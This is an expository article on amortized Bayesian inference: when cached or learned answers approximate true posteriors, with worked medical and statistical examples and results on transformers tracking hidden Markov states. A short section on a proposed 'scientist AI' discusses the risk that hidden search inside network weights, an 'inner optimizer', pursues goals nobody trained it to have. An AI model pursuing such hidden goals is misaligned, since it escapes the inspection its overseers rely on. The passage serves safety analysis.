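# When cached answers approximate Bayesian posteriors well

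## What does it mean to answer a probability question from a cache?

Bayesian inference revises probabilities in light of evidence. It starts from a prior, the probability of each possible state of affairs before the evidence comes in, and ends with a posterior, the probabilities afterwards. Bayes' rule determines the posterior exactly, but calculating it can take an enormous amount of computation. It takes less computation to reuse earlier work, either by looking up a stored answer or by running a neural network trained on past cases. Both methods give cached answers. How close these answers are to the true posterior depends on the structure of the problem and on which questions people ask.

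### One disease, three symptoms

Suppose 1 percent of a clinic's patients have a certain disease. Among patients with the disease, 80 percent have a fever, 60 percent have a cough and 50 percent have a rash. Among the other patients, the figures are 10, 20 and 1 percent. Within each group, the symptoms occur independently.

The 1 percent is the prior. The other figures give the likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis. Now a patient comes in with a fever and no cough, and nobody has looked for a rash. Bayes' rule multiplies prior by likelihood for each hypothesis, then divides by the total so that the results add up to 1:

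$$P(\text{disease} \mid \text{fever, no cough}) = \frac{0.01 \times 0.8 \times 0.4}{0.01 \times 0.8 \times 0.4 + 0.99 \times 0.1 \times 0.8} \approx 0.04$$

The posterior is about 4 percent. The rash drops out of the calculation because nobody observed it. For a patient with all three symptoms, the same arithmetic gives 92 percent.

A query is a request for one such number, given stated evidence. Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, formally define a query by the unknown variables of interest, the observed variables, and their observed values. The denominator usually takes the most computation because it sums over every hypothesis, as Kim, Wiseman and Rush (2018) point out in *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language*. Here there are only two hypotheses, but if a patient could have any combination of 30 diseases, the sum would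 have about a billion terms. For continuous unknowns, the sum becomes an integral, which in general nobody can compute exactly.

One way to avoid repeating the arithmetic would be to compute the answer to every possible query once and store the results. Each of the three symptoms is present, absent or unobserved, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 evidence patterns. With $n$ symptoms there are $3^n$ patterns. Ten symptoms give 59,049, twenty give about 3.5 billion, and forty give about 12 billion billion, which would take up about 49 exabytes at four bytes per answer. Real diagnostic models can be far bigger. *Universal Marginalizer for Amortised Inference and Embedding of Generative Models* (2018) describes tests on a medical model with more than 1,000 variables. If each variable can be present, absent or unobserved, the number of patterns has at least 478 digits.

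### Tables, networks and fresh computation

The simplest kind of cache is a lookup table, which gives exact answers but only to the queries it stores. A trained neural network can take its place. The network is a function with a fixed number of adjustable weights that takes an encoding of the evidence and outputs a probability in one pass, using the same amount of computation however unusual the evidence is. It gives an answer for all $3^n$ patterns, including those absent from its training, but its answer for any particular pattern is not guaranteed to be right.

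The alternative to using a cache is query-time computation, which is done afresh for each query. Markov chain Monte Carlo, for example, moves randomly among possible explanations of this patient's symptoms, visiting each in proportion to its posterior probability. Variational inference adjusts the parameters of a simple distribution to fit this patient's posterior as closely as possible. A language model's written step-by-step reasoning is also query-time computation. Ritchie, Horsfall and Goodman (2016) note in *Deep Amortized Inference for Probabilistic Programs* that the standard methods start from scratch every time, even though the answer to one query should give some information about how to answer the next.

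### Paying for inference in advance

Amortized inference means doing the bulk of the computation once, in training, so that later queries need little. Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman (2013), in *Learning Stochastic Inverses*, came to the idea from a puzzle about perception. People recognise words and objects within a few hundred milliseconds, barely long enough for a single pass from the senses to an interpretation, but sampling algorithms tend to need many iterations. They proposed that people and robots meet many similar inference problems and can do part of the work beforehand.

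Their method works because simulating a model is easy even when inverting it is hard. In the clinic, a program would draw a disease status from the prior, then draw symptoms given that status, and repeat this many times. Among the simulated patients with a fever and no cough, the fraction who have the disease approaches the posterior as the sample grows. But counting needs many examples of each symptom pattern, and unusual patterns rarely appear in the simulations. Stuhlmüller and colleagues therefore also tried predictors that generalise from one pattern to another. On a 12-variable network, a logistic regression with interaction terms did better than counting when there were few training samples. It learned faster because it was limited to answers of a particular form, but the correct answers did not quite fit that form, so counting eventually overtook it.

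Gershman and Goodman tested whether people also save computation by reusing earlier results. They told 146 participants about a hierarchy of military officers, some of whom might defect after a bribe, and asked for judgements about particular officers. One question contained a simpler one as an intermediate step. When participants answered the simpler question first, their answers to it predicted their answers to the harder one, with a correlation of 0.28. When the harder question came first, there was no significant correlation. The effect is modest, but it would be expected if people store and reuse results.

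Neural networks soon replaced the counts and regressions. In *Inference Networks for Sequential Monte Carlo in Graphical Models*, Paige and Wood (2016) trained their networks entirely offline, before any real dataset arrived. In *A Universal Marginalizer for Amortized Inference in Generative Models*, Douglas, Zarov and colleagues (2017) used one network for every evidence pattern.

To train their network, a program draws a simulated patient with every disease and symptom filled in. It picks a masking probability at random between 0 and 1 and hides each variable with that probability. The network receives what remains, along with a code that marks the hidden entries as unobserved, and outputs a probability for every variable. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to reduce a penalty called cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to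 the true value.

Training the network doesn't require anyone to know a posterior. Suppose 4 percent of the simulated patients with a fever, no cough and a hidden rash have the disease. If the network outputs $q$ for that pattern, its average penalty there is $-0.04 \log q - 0.96 \log(1-q)$, which is smallest when $q$ equals the posterior, 0.04. Lowering the penalty therefore moves the network's output towards the posterior.

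A network trained this way can also speed up computation at query time. Douglas and colleagues tested this with importance sampling, which draws random cases and weights them by how well they fit the evidence. The sampler alone reached a 92 percent correlation with the reference posteriors after 2 million samples. With the network's outputs mixed in to guide the draws, it passed 95 percent after 250,000.

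### Measuring the error

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. It runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1. For a yes-or-no unknown, it is the difference between the two probabilities, so a cached answer of 1 percent is 0.91 away from a posterior of 92 percent.

Research on neural networks more often uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two distributions:

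$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_z q(z) \log \frac{q(z)}{p(z)}$$

The KL divergence is zero only when $q$ and $p$ agree, has no upper limit, and can change when $q$ and $p$ are swapped. For the answers of 1 and 92 percent, it is 2.5 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) with the cached answer as $q$, and 4.0 nats with the roles swapped. Cross-entropy training minimises the swapped version. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, states that the total variation distance is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. A divergence of 0.02 nats therefore means that every probability is within 0.1 of the truth, while at 2 nats or more the inequality sets no limit.

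These measures apply to one query at a time. To score a whole network, one has to average over queries, and the weights in that average are the query distribution: how often each possible query comes up. Writing $\lambda$ for those weights, the average error is

$$\sum_{\text{queries}} \lambda(\text{query}) \times \mathrm{TV}(\text{cached answer}, \text{posterior})$$

An average error like this can be small even when some answers are badly wrong. Suppose the clinic checks all three symptoms in every patient, but its software ignores them and always outputs 1 percent. The average error is only about 1.6 percentage points, because most patients have few symptoms and a posterior near zero. For a patient with all three symptoms, the output is off by 91 points, since 24 of every 26 such patients have the disease. Only 26 patients in 10,000 have all three symptoms, so they barely affect the average.

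Something similar happens with real networks. The best network that Douglas and colleagues trained had a mean absolute error of about 0.005, but the error on the worst-estimated variable for each set of evidence averaged about 0.30. Some of that larger error may be noise in the reference answers, which were estimates from 300 million simulated cases. Also, the probabilities of many variables in such a model probably hardly change with the evidence, which would lower the mean error without making the network more useful.

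The queries a network is trained on may be distributed differently from those it answers in use. The rule for hiding variables during training determines which queries it sees. In *Masking schemes for universal marginalisers*, Gautam, Lomeli and colleagues (2020) compared several rules on a 24-variable medical model, small enough to compute exact posteriors. One rule revealed only variables closely connected to a randomly chosen disease: its risk factors, its symptoms, and other causes of those symptoms. The network trained with this rule was competitive with the others on test queries built the same way. On evidence chosen uniformly at random, it got progressively worse as the number of observed variables grew. Gautam and colleagues attribute this to evidence patterns that the rule never produced.

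### Two sources of error

Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, split the error of a trained inference network into two parts. A variational autoencoder is a model that explains each image by a short list of hidden numbers, and the posterior is the distribution of those numbers given the image. A network called the encoder approximates it, typically by outputting the mean and spread of a bell curve for each hidden number. Let $p$ be the posterior, $q$ the encoder's approximation, and $q^*$ the best approximation of the same form, which one finds by optimising for that single image. Then

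$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(q^* \,\|\, p)}_{\text{approximation gap}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) - \mathrm{KL}(q^* \,\|\, p)}_{\text{amortization gap}}$$

The approximation gap comes from the choice of family. If the posterior has two separate peaks, no single bell curve will match it, however much computation goes into the fit. The amortization gap is the accuracy lost by using one shared function for every image instead of fitting each image separately.

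On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the two gaps were about equal, at 1.43 nats for approximation and 1.34 for amortization. On a simplified version of CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, they were 14.75 and 37.47 nats. Cremer and colleagues measured both gaps on training images, so unfamiliar inputs cannot explain the amortization gap. The models were small, and the CIFAR-10 figures come from just 100 images, but the shared function was clearly the larger source of error on the harder data. Shu, Bui and colleagues (2018), in *Amortized Inference Regularization*, write both gaps as averages over the data, so the same encoder can have a small gap on one mix of queries and a large gap on another.

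A single yes-or-no query has no approximation gap, because the posterior is one number between 0 and 1 and a network can output any such number. Any remaining error is amortization gap.

### The scientist AI

A "scientist AI" would also answer yes-or-no queries. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes it as a safer kind of AI, a predictor with no goals of its own that is trained to approximate the posterior probability of statements in ordinary language. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues) gives example queries, such as whether a drug will treat a lung disease or whether running a piece of code poses a security risk. The predictor could answer directly, in one pass, or average over explanations sampled for the query. Whether direct answers suffice affects safety as well as compute. Where they fall short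 of the posterior, training rewards computation at query time, or something like it inside the network, and a search process hidden in the network's weights is harder to inspect than written reasoning. Bengio and colleagues address the objection that such an "inner optimizer" might pursue goals nobody trained it to have, and argue that dangerous cases would be very rare.

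## When can one fixed function stand in for case-by-case inference?

A scientist AI that answered directly would put every query through the same function. This works only if some function gives the right answers and is small enough to store and train. Whether any function can give the right answers depends on what information it receives.

### Equal inputs need equal answers

Margossian and Blei (2023), in *Amortized Variational Inference*, work out when such a function exists for a common type of statistical model. For example, the model might describe $N$ pupils who sit a test. Pupil $n$ has a known score $x_n$ and an unknown ability $z_n$. Another unknown, $\theta$, such as how easy the test was, affects every score. The task is to find a distribution over each pupil's ability.

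Factorized variational inference gives each pupil a separate distribution, such as a bell curve with its own mean and variance. It adjusts all of these until their product is as close as possible to the posterior in KL divergence. Let $\nu_n^*$ be the best mean and variance for pupil $n$. Amortized variational inference instead learns one function $f$ that turns any score into a mean and variance. It does as well as the separate fits if

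$$f(x_n) = \nu_n^* \quad \text{for every } n$$

Margossian and Blei call the search for such an $f$ the amortization interpolation problem, and they call a solution an ideal inference function. Sometimes there is no solution. A function gives the same output for the same input, so if two pupils have equal scores but different best distributions, no function of the score can be right for both, even with a bigger network or longer training.

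Their main theorem identifies the models that avoid this problem. In a simple hierarchical model, each ability depends on nothing except $\theta$, and each score depends only on $\theta$ and that pupil's own ability:

$$p(x, z, \theta) = p(\theta) \times \prod_{n} \big[\, p(x_n \mid \theta, z_n) \times p(z_n \mid \theta) \,\big]$$

Every model of this form has an ideal inference function. Other pupils' scores matter only through the information they give about $\theta$, which is the same for the whole class. Two pupils with equal scores therefore get equal answers.

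The theorem also has a converse for models where each observation depends on its own unknown, the observations are independent given all the unknowns, and the same formulas hold for every $n$. Among these, only the simple hierarchical pattern guarantees an ideal inference function whatever the distributions are. Some individual models with other patterns also have one, but the cases Margossian and Blei know of are trivial, such as a model so symmetric that every unknown gets the same answer.

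### Three numbers for ten thousand pupils

In one example, the ideal function is a straight line. Abilities follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and each score is $\theta + \tau z_n$ plus noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Nothing is known about $\theta$ in advance. If $\bar{x}$ is the class average, the best mean for pupil $n$ is

$$\frac{\tau}{\sigma^2 + \tau^2}\,(x_n - \bar{x})$$

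and the best variance is the same for everyone. The function needs a slope, an intercept and a variance, so three numbers are enough for any class size. Margossian and Blei tested this on 10,000 simulated observations. Separate fits need 20,000 numbers, a mean and a variance for each observation. The straight line fitted just as well and took about a tenth of the time to train.

Their more complicated models needed neural networks, but not large ones. For a nonlinear version of the same model, two hidden layers of four units each were enough, although some training runs had not converged after 20,000 steps. For 10,000 small pictures of clothing, the network matched the separate fits once its layers had 64 units.

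The straight line is only right for the class it was fitted to, because its intercept depends on the class average. With $\tau = \sigma = 1$, a pupil who scores 7 in a class averaging 5 has an estimated ability of 1. In a class averaging 7, the same score gives an estimate of 0, but the old line would still give 1. Margossian and Blei's theorem applies to one dataset at a time, and they leave open how accurate the learned function is on new data. Reusing the function across classes would require the class average as a second input.

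### Time series

Extra inputs can also fix the problem within a single dataset. In what Margossian and Blei call a saw time series, each unknown depends on the previous reading, so two equal readings can need different answers if different readings came before them. A function of both the current and previous readings solves this. On 1,000 simulated readings, a two-input network with four units per layer matched the separate fits, but a one-input network with 20 units per layer did not.

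Adding a few inputs is not enough for a hidden Markov model, in which an unobserved state changes from step to step and each reading is a noisy measurement of the current state. Every reading carries some information about every state, and the amount depends on how far apart they are in time. Margossian and Blei conclude that, in general, no function of only some of the readings is ideal.

A small example shows why. Suppose the hidden state starts at exactly 0 and moves at each step by a random amount with standard deviation 1. The readings have noise of the same size, and all 100 of them happen to equal 1. The posterior means for the first three states are about 0.62, 0.85 and 0.94, and later ones get closer and closer to 1. But any window of readings contains nothing but ones, so a function of the window has to give the same mean every time. (Margossian and Blei's own example is similar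 but treats the starting value as completely unknown. In that case the posterior mean is actually 1 at every step, so their argument needs a known start or something like it.)

In this example the error from using a window would soon be negligible, because the mean is within 0.0001 of 1 by the tenth step. A short window can be almost right even where no ideal function exists, provided the influence of the model's past fades quickly enough.

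The problem disappears if the function receives all the evidence. For a fixed model, the evidence determines the posterior, so identical queries always have the same correct answer. This holds for the clinic's queries as long as each one includes everything relevant. If two clinics have different disease rates and the query omits which clinic the patient visited, the same symptoms can have different correct answers.

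### Matching another approximation

Margossian and Blei's theorem compares two variational methods with each other, not with the true posterior. An ideal inference function has no amortization gap, but it has the same approximation gap as the factorized method it matches.

In the test example, suppose one pupil takes the test, again with $\tau = \sigma = 1$. The score gives no information about the pupil's ability, because an easy or hard test could explain it equally well, so the posterior for ability is the same as the prior, with variance 1. The factorized method treats ability and test difficulty as independent and gives a variance of 0.5. The total variation distance between the two distributions is about 0.17, even though the amortization gap is zero. With $N$ pupils the correct variance is $0.5 + 0.5/N$, so the error is small in a class of 30. When the posterior is Gaussian and its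 variables are correlated, the factorized method always underestimates the variance of at least some of them.

Margossian and Blei suggest an informal check for an amortization gap, which is to run a few steps of separate optimization starting from the trained function's answers and see whether the fit improves. In difficult problems, any improvement may take many steps to appear, so the check can miss a gap. It also can't detect the kind of error in the one-pupil example, since the separate fit makes the same error.

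### How many answers would a table need?

Even when the right function exists, it may be too large to store. If similar data have similar posteriors, a table can give one answer to a whole group of cases. Suppose that for any two datasets $y$ and $y'$,

$$\mathrm{TV}\big(p(\cdot \mid y),\, p(\cdot \mid y')\big) \le L\,\lVert y - y' \rVert$$

Under a Lipschitz condition, the posterior changes by at most $L$ times the change in the data. (The condition is local if $L$ can differ from region to region.) One can then divide the possible data into cells and store the exact posterior for the centre of each cell. Using that posterior for any other point in the cell gives an error of at most $L$ times the point's distance from the centre.

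Say the data consist of $d$ numbers between 0 and 1, with $L = 5$ and a largest acceptable error of 0.05. Every point has to be within 0.05/5 = 0.01 of a centre. A cubic cell with side $s$ has corners $s\sqrt{d}/2$ from its centre, so the side can be at most $0.02/\sqrt{d}$, and the table needs about $(50\sqrt{d})^d$ cells:

| Numbers in the data | Cells needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50 |
| 2 | about 5,000 |
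| 3 | about 650,000 |
| 10 | about $10^{22}$ |

Arranging the centres better would help a little, but a ball of radius 0.01 fills so little of the ten-dimensional cube that covering the cube takes at least $4 \times 10^{19}$ balls.

Sprungk (2019), in *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems*, proved that posteriors are stable in this way under fairly mild conditions, mainly that the likelihood is bounded. The total variation distance between two posteriors is at most the average change in the log-likelihood divided by $Z$, the average likelihood, scaled so that the best-fitting hypothesis has a likelihood of 1. Both averages are taken over the prior. The result also covers changes in the data, for example when the noise is Gaussian.

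If the data are precise, few hypotheses fit them well and $Z$ is small, so the bound allows large changes in the posterior. Sprungk's upper bounds therefore suggest that the posterior can become more sensitive as it becomes more concentrated. Cvetković and Lie (2025), in *Upper and lower bounds for local Lipschitz stability of Bayesian posteriors*, also proved lower bounds, which show that in general sensitivity must increase. Sprungk's bounds for changes in the prior also divide by $Z$, so a network trained on simulations from a slightly wrong prior may have its largest errors where the evidence is most informative.

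When an unknown quantity has a Gaussian prior with standard deviation 1 and is measured once with Gaussian noise, $L$ is about 0.28 if the noise has a standard deviation of 1, about 4 if it is 0.1, and about 40 if it is 0.01. $L$ grows because more precise instruments give narrower posteriors, and a stored posterior for slightly different data can then have almost no overlap with the correct one. In ten dimensions, multiplying $L$ by ten multiplies the number of cells by ten billion.

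Stability is even less useful when the evidence is a set of yes-or-no facts, because there may be no small changes. In the clinic, a patient with a fever and a cough has an 11 percent chance of having the disease without a rash and a 92 percent chance with one. A table that reused the answer from the most similar patient could be off by 81 percentage points. Written questions have the same problem, since adding the word "not" can reverse the answer.

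A neural network can do much better than a grid, but only if the map from data to posterior has more structure than the Lipschitz condition requires. In the test example, the map is a straight line, so three numbers can replace the whole grid at any precision. In the clinic example, symptoms are independent within each group, so each one adds a fixed amount to the log odds of disease. With 40 such symptoms, a formula with 81 weights (one for the prior and two for each symptom, for present and absent) gives the exact posterior for all 12 billion billion evidence patterns. Without such structure, a network would in the worst case need storage that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, as the grid does.

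### Limiting the questions

A cache can also be small because people only ask certain questions. Khardon and Roth (1994) developed this idea for logic in *Learning to Reason*. Researchers had usually treated learning a formula that describes the world and working out what follows from it as separate problems. Both can be intractable. Khardon and Roth instead judged a system by how well it answered queries after interacting with the world, regardless of what it stored. They found an efficient algorithm that meets this standard for a class of problems where no efficient method can reason from the formula, and another for a class that was not known to be learnable in the traditional sense.

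The stored part could be a list of examples. In *Reasoning with Models*, Khardon and Roth (1994) replace the formula with a set of states of the world that satisfy it, called characteristic models. The system then checks whether a query is true in all of them. For a restricted set of queries, this always gives the correct answer.

Restricting the queries can reduce how much must be stored. Forty yes-or-no facts about a patient have about a trillion possible combinations. Suppose each query asks whether an either-or statement about two of the facts is guaranteed, such as "either the patient has no fever or the patient has an infection". That statement is guaranteed unless some possible patient has a fever and no infection. So for each pair of facts, it is enough to store one possible patient, if there is one, for each of the four combinations. There are 780 pairs, so the list has at most 3,120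 entries.

Khardon and Roth's guarantee is limited to queries like this, about whether a statement built from yes-or-no facts follows from what is known, so the answers are true or false rather than probabilities. But restricting the queries can also keep a table of probabilities small. If a clinic records 40 yes-or-no variables and only asks how probable one of them is given the value of one other, it needs 40 × 39 × 2 = 3,120 stored answers. This is true however complicated the dependencies are, although working out the answers beforehand might take a lot of computation. The table also can't be used by a doctor who wants to take two symptoms into account.

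### Adjusting the function to each input

When neither the structure of the problem nor a limit on the queries makes a small function accurate, one option is to adjust the function to each input. In *Instance-Adaptive Parametrization for Amortized Variational Inference*, Pollastro, Apicella and colleagues (2026) added a hypernetwork, which is a network that outputs weights for another network, to a variational autoencoder. For each input, the hypernetwork produces a small correction to the encoder's weights, and the corrected encoder outputs the approximate posterior. This takes a single pass, with no optimization at query time.

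The corrections can always be zero, so the best possible version of the new system is at least as good as the original encoder. Pollastro and colleagues acknowledge that training may not find an improvement. They measured the actual effect on a synthetic problem with 5,000 cases, in which two hidden numbers produce three noisy observations. Because they knew the process that generated the data, they could compare the encoder's answers with the true posterior.

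The original encoder's mean was, on average, 1.44 posterior standard deviations from the posterior's peak. With the hypernetwork, this distance fell to 0.56, and the posterior density at the mean rose from 53 to 84 percent of its peak value. Since the model and the family of distributions stayed the same, the whole improvement in fit, about 1.5 nats, was a reduction in the amortization gap.

But part of the gap remained. If the posterior were Gaussian and the encoder had its spread exactly right, an error of 0.56 standard deviations would correspond to a total variation distance of about 0.22, down from 0.53. The system had trained on these same cases, so the errors did not come from unfamiliar inputs. Pollastro and colleagues don't report the best possible fit for each case, so the exact size of the remaining gap is unclear.

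An ordinary encoder could match the encoder with a hypernetwork, but it needed about 116 weights instead of 68. This makes sense because an encoder with a hypernetwork is still one fixed function of its input. It uses its weights more efficiently, but it still gives the same answer whenever the input is the same.

Pollastro and colleagues also tested the method on three image collections, and the fit to new images improved on all three. On handwritten digits, the gain was about 0.7 nats. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from better inference, because they also kept training the part of the model that generates images.

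Vafaii, Galor and Yates (2024), in *Brain-like variational inference*, removed the encoder and computed each answer through repeated updates for that input. In their experiments, these iterative models consistently outperformed amortized ones, and their main model used 25 times fewer parameters. They also note that few studies have systematically compared the two approaches.

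## Why do sparse, local dependencies make quick answers accurate?

In the clinic, a formula with 81 weights could replace a table of 12 billion billion answers because the symptoms are independent given the disease. In most problems, though, variables affect each other through other variables. Exact inference can still take little computation if each variable interacts directly with only a few others and the links don't form too many overlapping loops. Treewidth measures how far the links are from forming a tree. It is easiest to understand through variable elimination, a standard method of exact inference.

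### Eliminating one variable at a time

Suppose it is winter half of the time. In winter, 20 percent of a hospital's patients have flu and the ward is crowded 80 percent of the time. In summer, the figures are 10 and 20 percent. Flu and crowding are independent within each season. The chance of a long stay depends on both:

| | Crowded ward | Uncrowded ward |
|---|---|---|
| Flu | 90% | 50% |
| No flu | 30% | 10% |

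A patient has had a long stay, and nobody recorded the season or the crowding. Variable elimination finds the probability of flu by removing the other unknowns one at a time.

1. Eliminate the season. For each combination of flu and crowding, multiply the probabilities that involve the season, then add winter and summer together. This gives 0.09 for flu in a crowded ward, 0.06 for flu in an uncrowded ward, 0.41 for no flu in a crowded ward and 0.44 for neither.
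2. Eliminate crowding. Multiply each of these numbers by the matching chance of a long stay, then add the crowded and uncrowded cases. This gives 0.09 × 0.9 + 0.06 × 0.5 = 0.111 with flu and 0.41 × 0.3 + 0.44 × 0.1 = 0.167 without.
3. Divide by the total. The posterior is 0.111 / (0.111 + 0.167), or about 40 percent, up from 15 percent before the evidence.

Treewidth is defined on a graph that links any two variables appearing in the same probability table. Eliminating a variable multiplies all the tables that contain it, which produces a table over the variable and its neighbours. Summing the variable out then leaves a table that links those neighbours to each other. The width of an elimination order is the largest number of neighbours that any variable has when it is eliminated, and the treewidth is the smallest width that any order achieves. In the hospital example, the season has two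 neighbours (flu and crowding), and no order has a width below 2. A tree has treewidth 1, a single loop has treewidth 2, and a group of variables that all link to each other has a treewidth one less than its size.

The order in which variables are eliminated greatly affects the amount of computation. In a clinic with one disease and 40 symptoms, eliminating the disease first would create a table of about a trillion entries over all 40 symptoms, while eliminating the symptoms first never involves more than two variables at once.

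With $n$ variables that have $k$ states each, and treewidth $w$, a good order takes roughly

$$n \times k^{\,w+1}$$

multiplications. For 100 yes-or-no variables, that is 1,600 at width 3 and about 215 billion at width 30. Adding up every combination of the 100 variables directly would take about $10^{30}$ terms.

### Width and depth

Low treewidth helps with cached answers as well as exact calculation. For a given target variable, elimination can perform the same sums and products whatever the evidence. Only the inputs change, with a zero ruling out each value that conflicts with an observation. A neural network could copy these operations using a few units for each. So if the treewidth is low, some fairly small network gives accurate answers for every evidence pattern, although training might not find it.

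But a small calculation can still require many sequential steps. In a chain, each variable links only to the ones before and after it, so the treewidth is 1. With 1,000 yes-or-no variables, elimination takes about 4,000 multiplications. If elimination starts at one end, each step needs the result of the previous one, so about 1,000 steps must run in sequence. A network with ten layers cannot copy that procedure in one pass.

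*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) describes this limit for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer processes all positions in a text in parallel, through a fixed number of layers. If each state depends on the previous state and the current input, the number of layers limits how many updates the transformer can follow. Written reasoning is one way around the limit, because the model can use its own output as new input.

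Another solution is to combine the steps in parallel. Each link in a chain corresponds to a small matrix of probabilities, and the answer depends on the product of all the matrices. Matrix products can be grouped in any way, so a network can multiply neighbouring pairs first, then neighbouring pairs of the results, and so on, finishing a thousand matrices in ten rounds. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) describes a version of this scheme that language models might use to track a series of rearrangements.

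Hu, Liu and Jin (2024), in *On Limitation of Transformer for Learning HMMs*, proved that a transformer with about $\log_2 T$ layers can do this for sequences of length $T$ from hidden Markov models whose states change deterministically. Their construction for random transitions needs much more numerical precision, because products of probabilities shrink exponentially with length. It also needs extra layers at the end to make the probabilities add up to 1.

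### When old evidence fades

A network also needs less depth if old evidence stops mattering. Suppose a machine is either working or faulty, and at each step it has a 0.9 chance of staying in the same state. A sensor then gives a yes-or-no reading. If $b$ is the current probability of a fault, the odds of a fault after the next reading are

$$r \times \frac{0.9\,b + 0.1\,(1-b)}{0.1\,b + 0.9\,(1-b)}$$

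where $r$ is the probability of that reading from a faulty machine divided by its probability from a working one.

Now imagine two engineers who start with different values of $b$ and see the same readings. One can measure their disagreement as the difference between their log odds. A reading multiplies both engineers' odds by the same $r$, so it leaves the disagreement unchanged. The chance that the machine has switched state always shrinks it, to at most 0.8 times its previous size. (The 0.8 is 0.9 − 0.1, and it applies when both engineers are close to 50 percent. When both are close to 88 percent, the factor is about 0.53.)

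After 21 steps, the disagreement is less than a hundredth of what it was. If the machine has a 0.99 chance of staying in the same state at each step, the factor is 0.98 and the same reduction can take 228 steps.

A table could use this by storing one answer for every possible run of the last 21 readings. For the 0.9 machine, it would need $2^{21}$, or about 2 million, entries, and every answer would be within 1 percentage point of the true posterior. So the amortization gap that Margossian and Blei found for hidden Markov models would be negligible in this case. For the 0.99 machine, a table over 228 readings would need about $4 \times 10^{68}$ entries.

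The recursive rule above needs no table. It stores the current value of $b$ and a few fixed numbers, and it is exact for both machines. But it has to process every reading in order or keep $b$ up to date between queries.

The same kind of fading occurs in larger models. *Transformers as Multi-task Learners* (2025) proves that a posterior over hidden states computed from only the most recent observations gradually approaches the one computed from the full history. The proof assumes that the observations carry enough information to tell the hidden states apart.

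### Short windows for long memories

Surprisingly, a short window can predict well on average even if old evidence never fades. Sharan, Kakade and colleagues (2016), in *Prediction with a Short Memory*, proved this for predictions of the next observation in a sequence. Let $I$ be the mutual information between the past and the future, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The best predictor that uses only the last $\ell$ observations satisfies

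$$\text{average KL error} \le \frac{I}{\ell}$$

compared with a predictor that uses the entire past.

At any step, the error of the short-window predictor equals the information that older observations would have added about the next one. Over a block of $\ell$ consecutive steps, these errors add up to at most $I$, the information that everything before the block carries about everything after its start. The average error is therefore at most $I/\ell$. Intuitively, each bad prediction means that the next observation reveals something about the distant past. That observation then enters the window and improves later predictions.

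For a hidden Markov model with $n$ states, $I$ is at most $\log n$, however slowly the model forgets. Sharan and colleagues give the example of a model that repeats a fixed binary sequence forever. If the sequence consists of 1,000 random digits, a window of about 20 digits almost always identifies the current position, which makes every later digit predictable.

For both machines, $I$ is at most $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats. A window of 35 readings therefore gives an average error of at most 0.02 nats, which by Pinsker's inequality means an average total variation distance of at most 0.1. By comparison, the influence of the 0.99 machine's starting state takes 228 readings to shrink a hundredfold. Fewer readings are enough for the theorem because it averages the error over time and concerns the next reading rather than the state of the machine.

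A small average error can hide a serious one. For example, if the last of 1,000 coin flips always copies the first, a predictor that sees only the previous 35 flips does as well as possible on the first 999. But it gives the last flip a 50 percent chance of heads when the outcome is already certain. Its average error is still only 0.0007 nats per flip. Sharan and colleagues see this as a problem with using average error to evaluate language models, because no short segment of a story contains its main message.

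Learning the best short-window predictor can also take a huge amount of data. A window of 35 yes-or-no readings has about 34 billion possible values, and a window of 35 words from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about $10^{164}$. Sharan and colleagues proved that some hidden Markov models need a window proportional to $\log n$ divided by the allowed error. They also showed that for some models, every efficient algorithm needs an amount of data that grows exponentially with the window length, assuming that a certain class of constraint problems is hard. With unlimited computation, far less data would be enough.

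### Transformers that track hidden states

In experiments, trained transformers do best on models in which old observations soon stop mattering. Hu and colleagues trained transformers with one to seven layers on sequences of up to 120 observations. For hidden Markov models with random transition probabilities, which usually have this property, the number of layers needed did not grow with sequence length. They also tested models in which each observation moves every state around a cycle, so every observation keeps mattering. For most of these, each extra layer roughly doubled the sequence length the transformer could handle.

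In one version of the cyclic task, the training data rarely revealed the hidden state, and even a transformer with seven layers was not deep enough for short sequences. A recurrent network with a single layer handled all the tasks at full length. Like the recursive rule, it updates a stored summary after each observation. When Hu and colleagues fed the transformer's output back in every 8 or 12 observations, transformers with three and four layers could handle sequences of 60, which had previously been too long for them.

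In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) gave a nine-layer transformer a new five-state hidden Markov model for each sequence, so it could not succeed by memorising particular models. They compared the entropy (uncertainty) of its answers with that of the exact posterior. On sequences of 20 observations, the length used in training, the average difference was 0.000075 bits. A plain feedforward network of the same size was off by about 0.41 bits, even though it also received the whole sequence.

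The transformer's error rose on longer sequences, to 0.0125 bits at 30 observations and 0.029 at 50. Because the error grows smoothly beyond the training length, Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the network learned a recursive rule that works at any position. But the error at 30 observations was about 170 times the error at 20, so the network's accuracy depended at least partly on the training length.

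The result also seems sensitive to details of the setup. A second transformer of almost the same size, which Agarwal and colleagues used to compare architectures, had an error of 0.049 bits at the training length, about 650 times that of the first. For the main task, they report a KL divergence of 0.00011 nats and a total variation distance of 0.018. These can't both be right, because by Pinsker's inequality a KL divergence that small limits the total variation distance to about 0.007. Either figure would be a small error.

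Some evidence about what happens inside such networks comes from Shai and colleagues, who trained transformers on data from a three-state hidden Markov model. They found that a linear function of the final layer's activations gave something close to the Bayesian posterior over the hidden states. *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (2026) builds on this finding.

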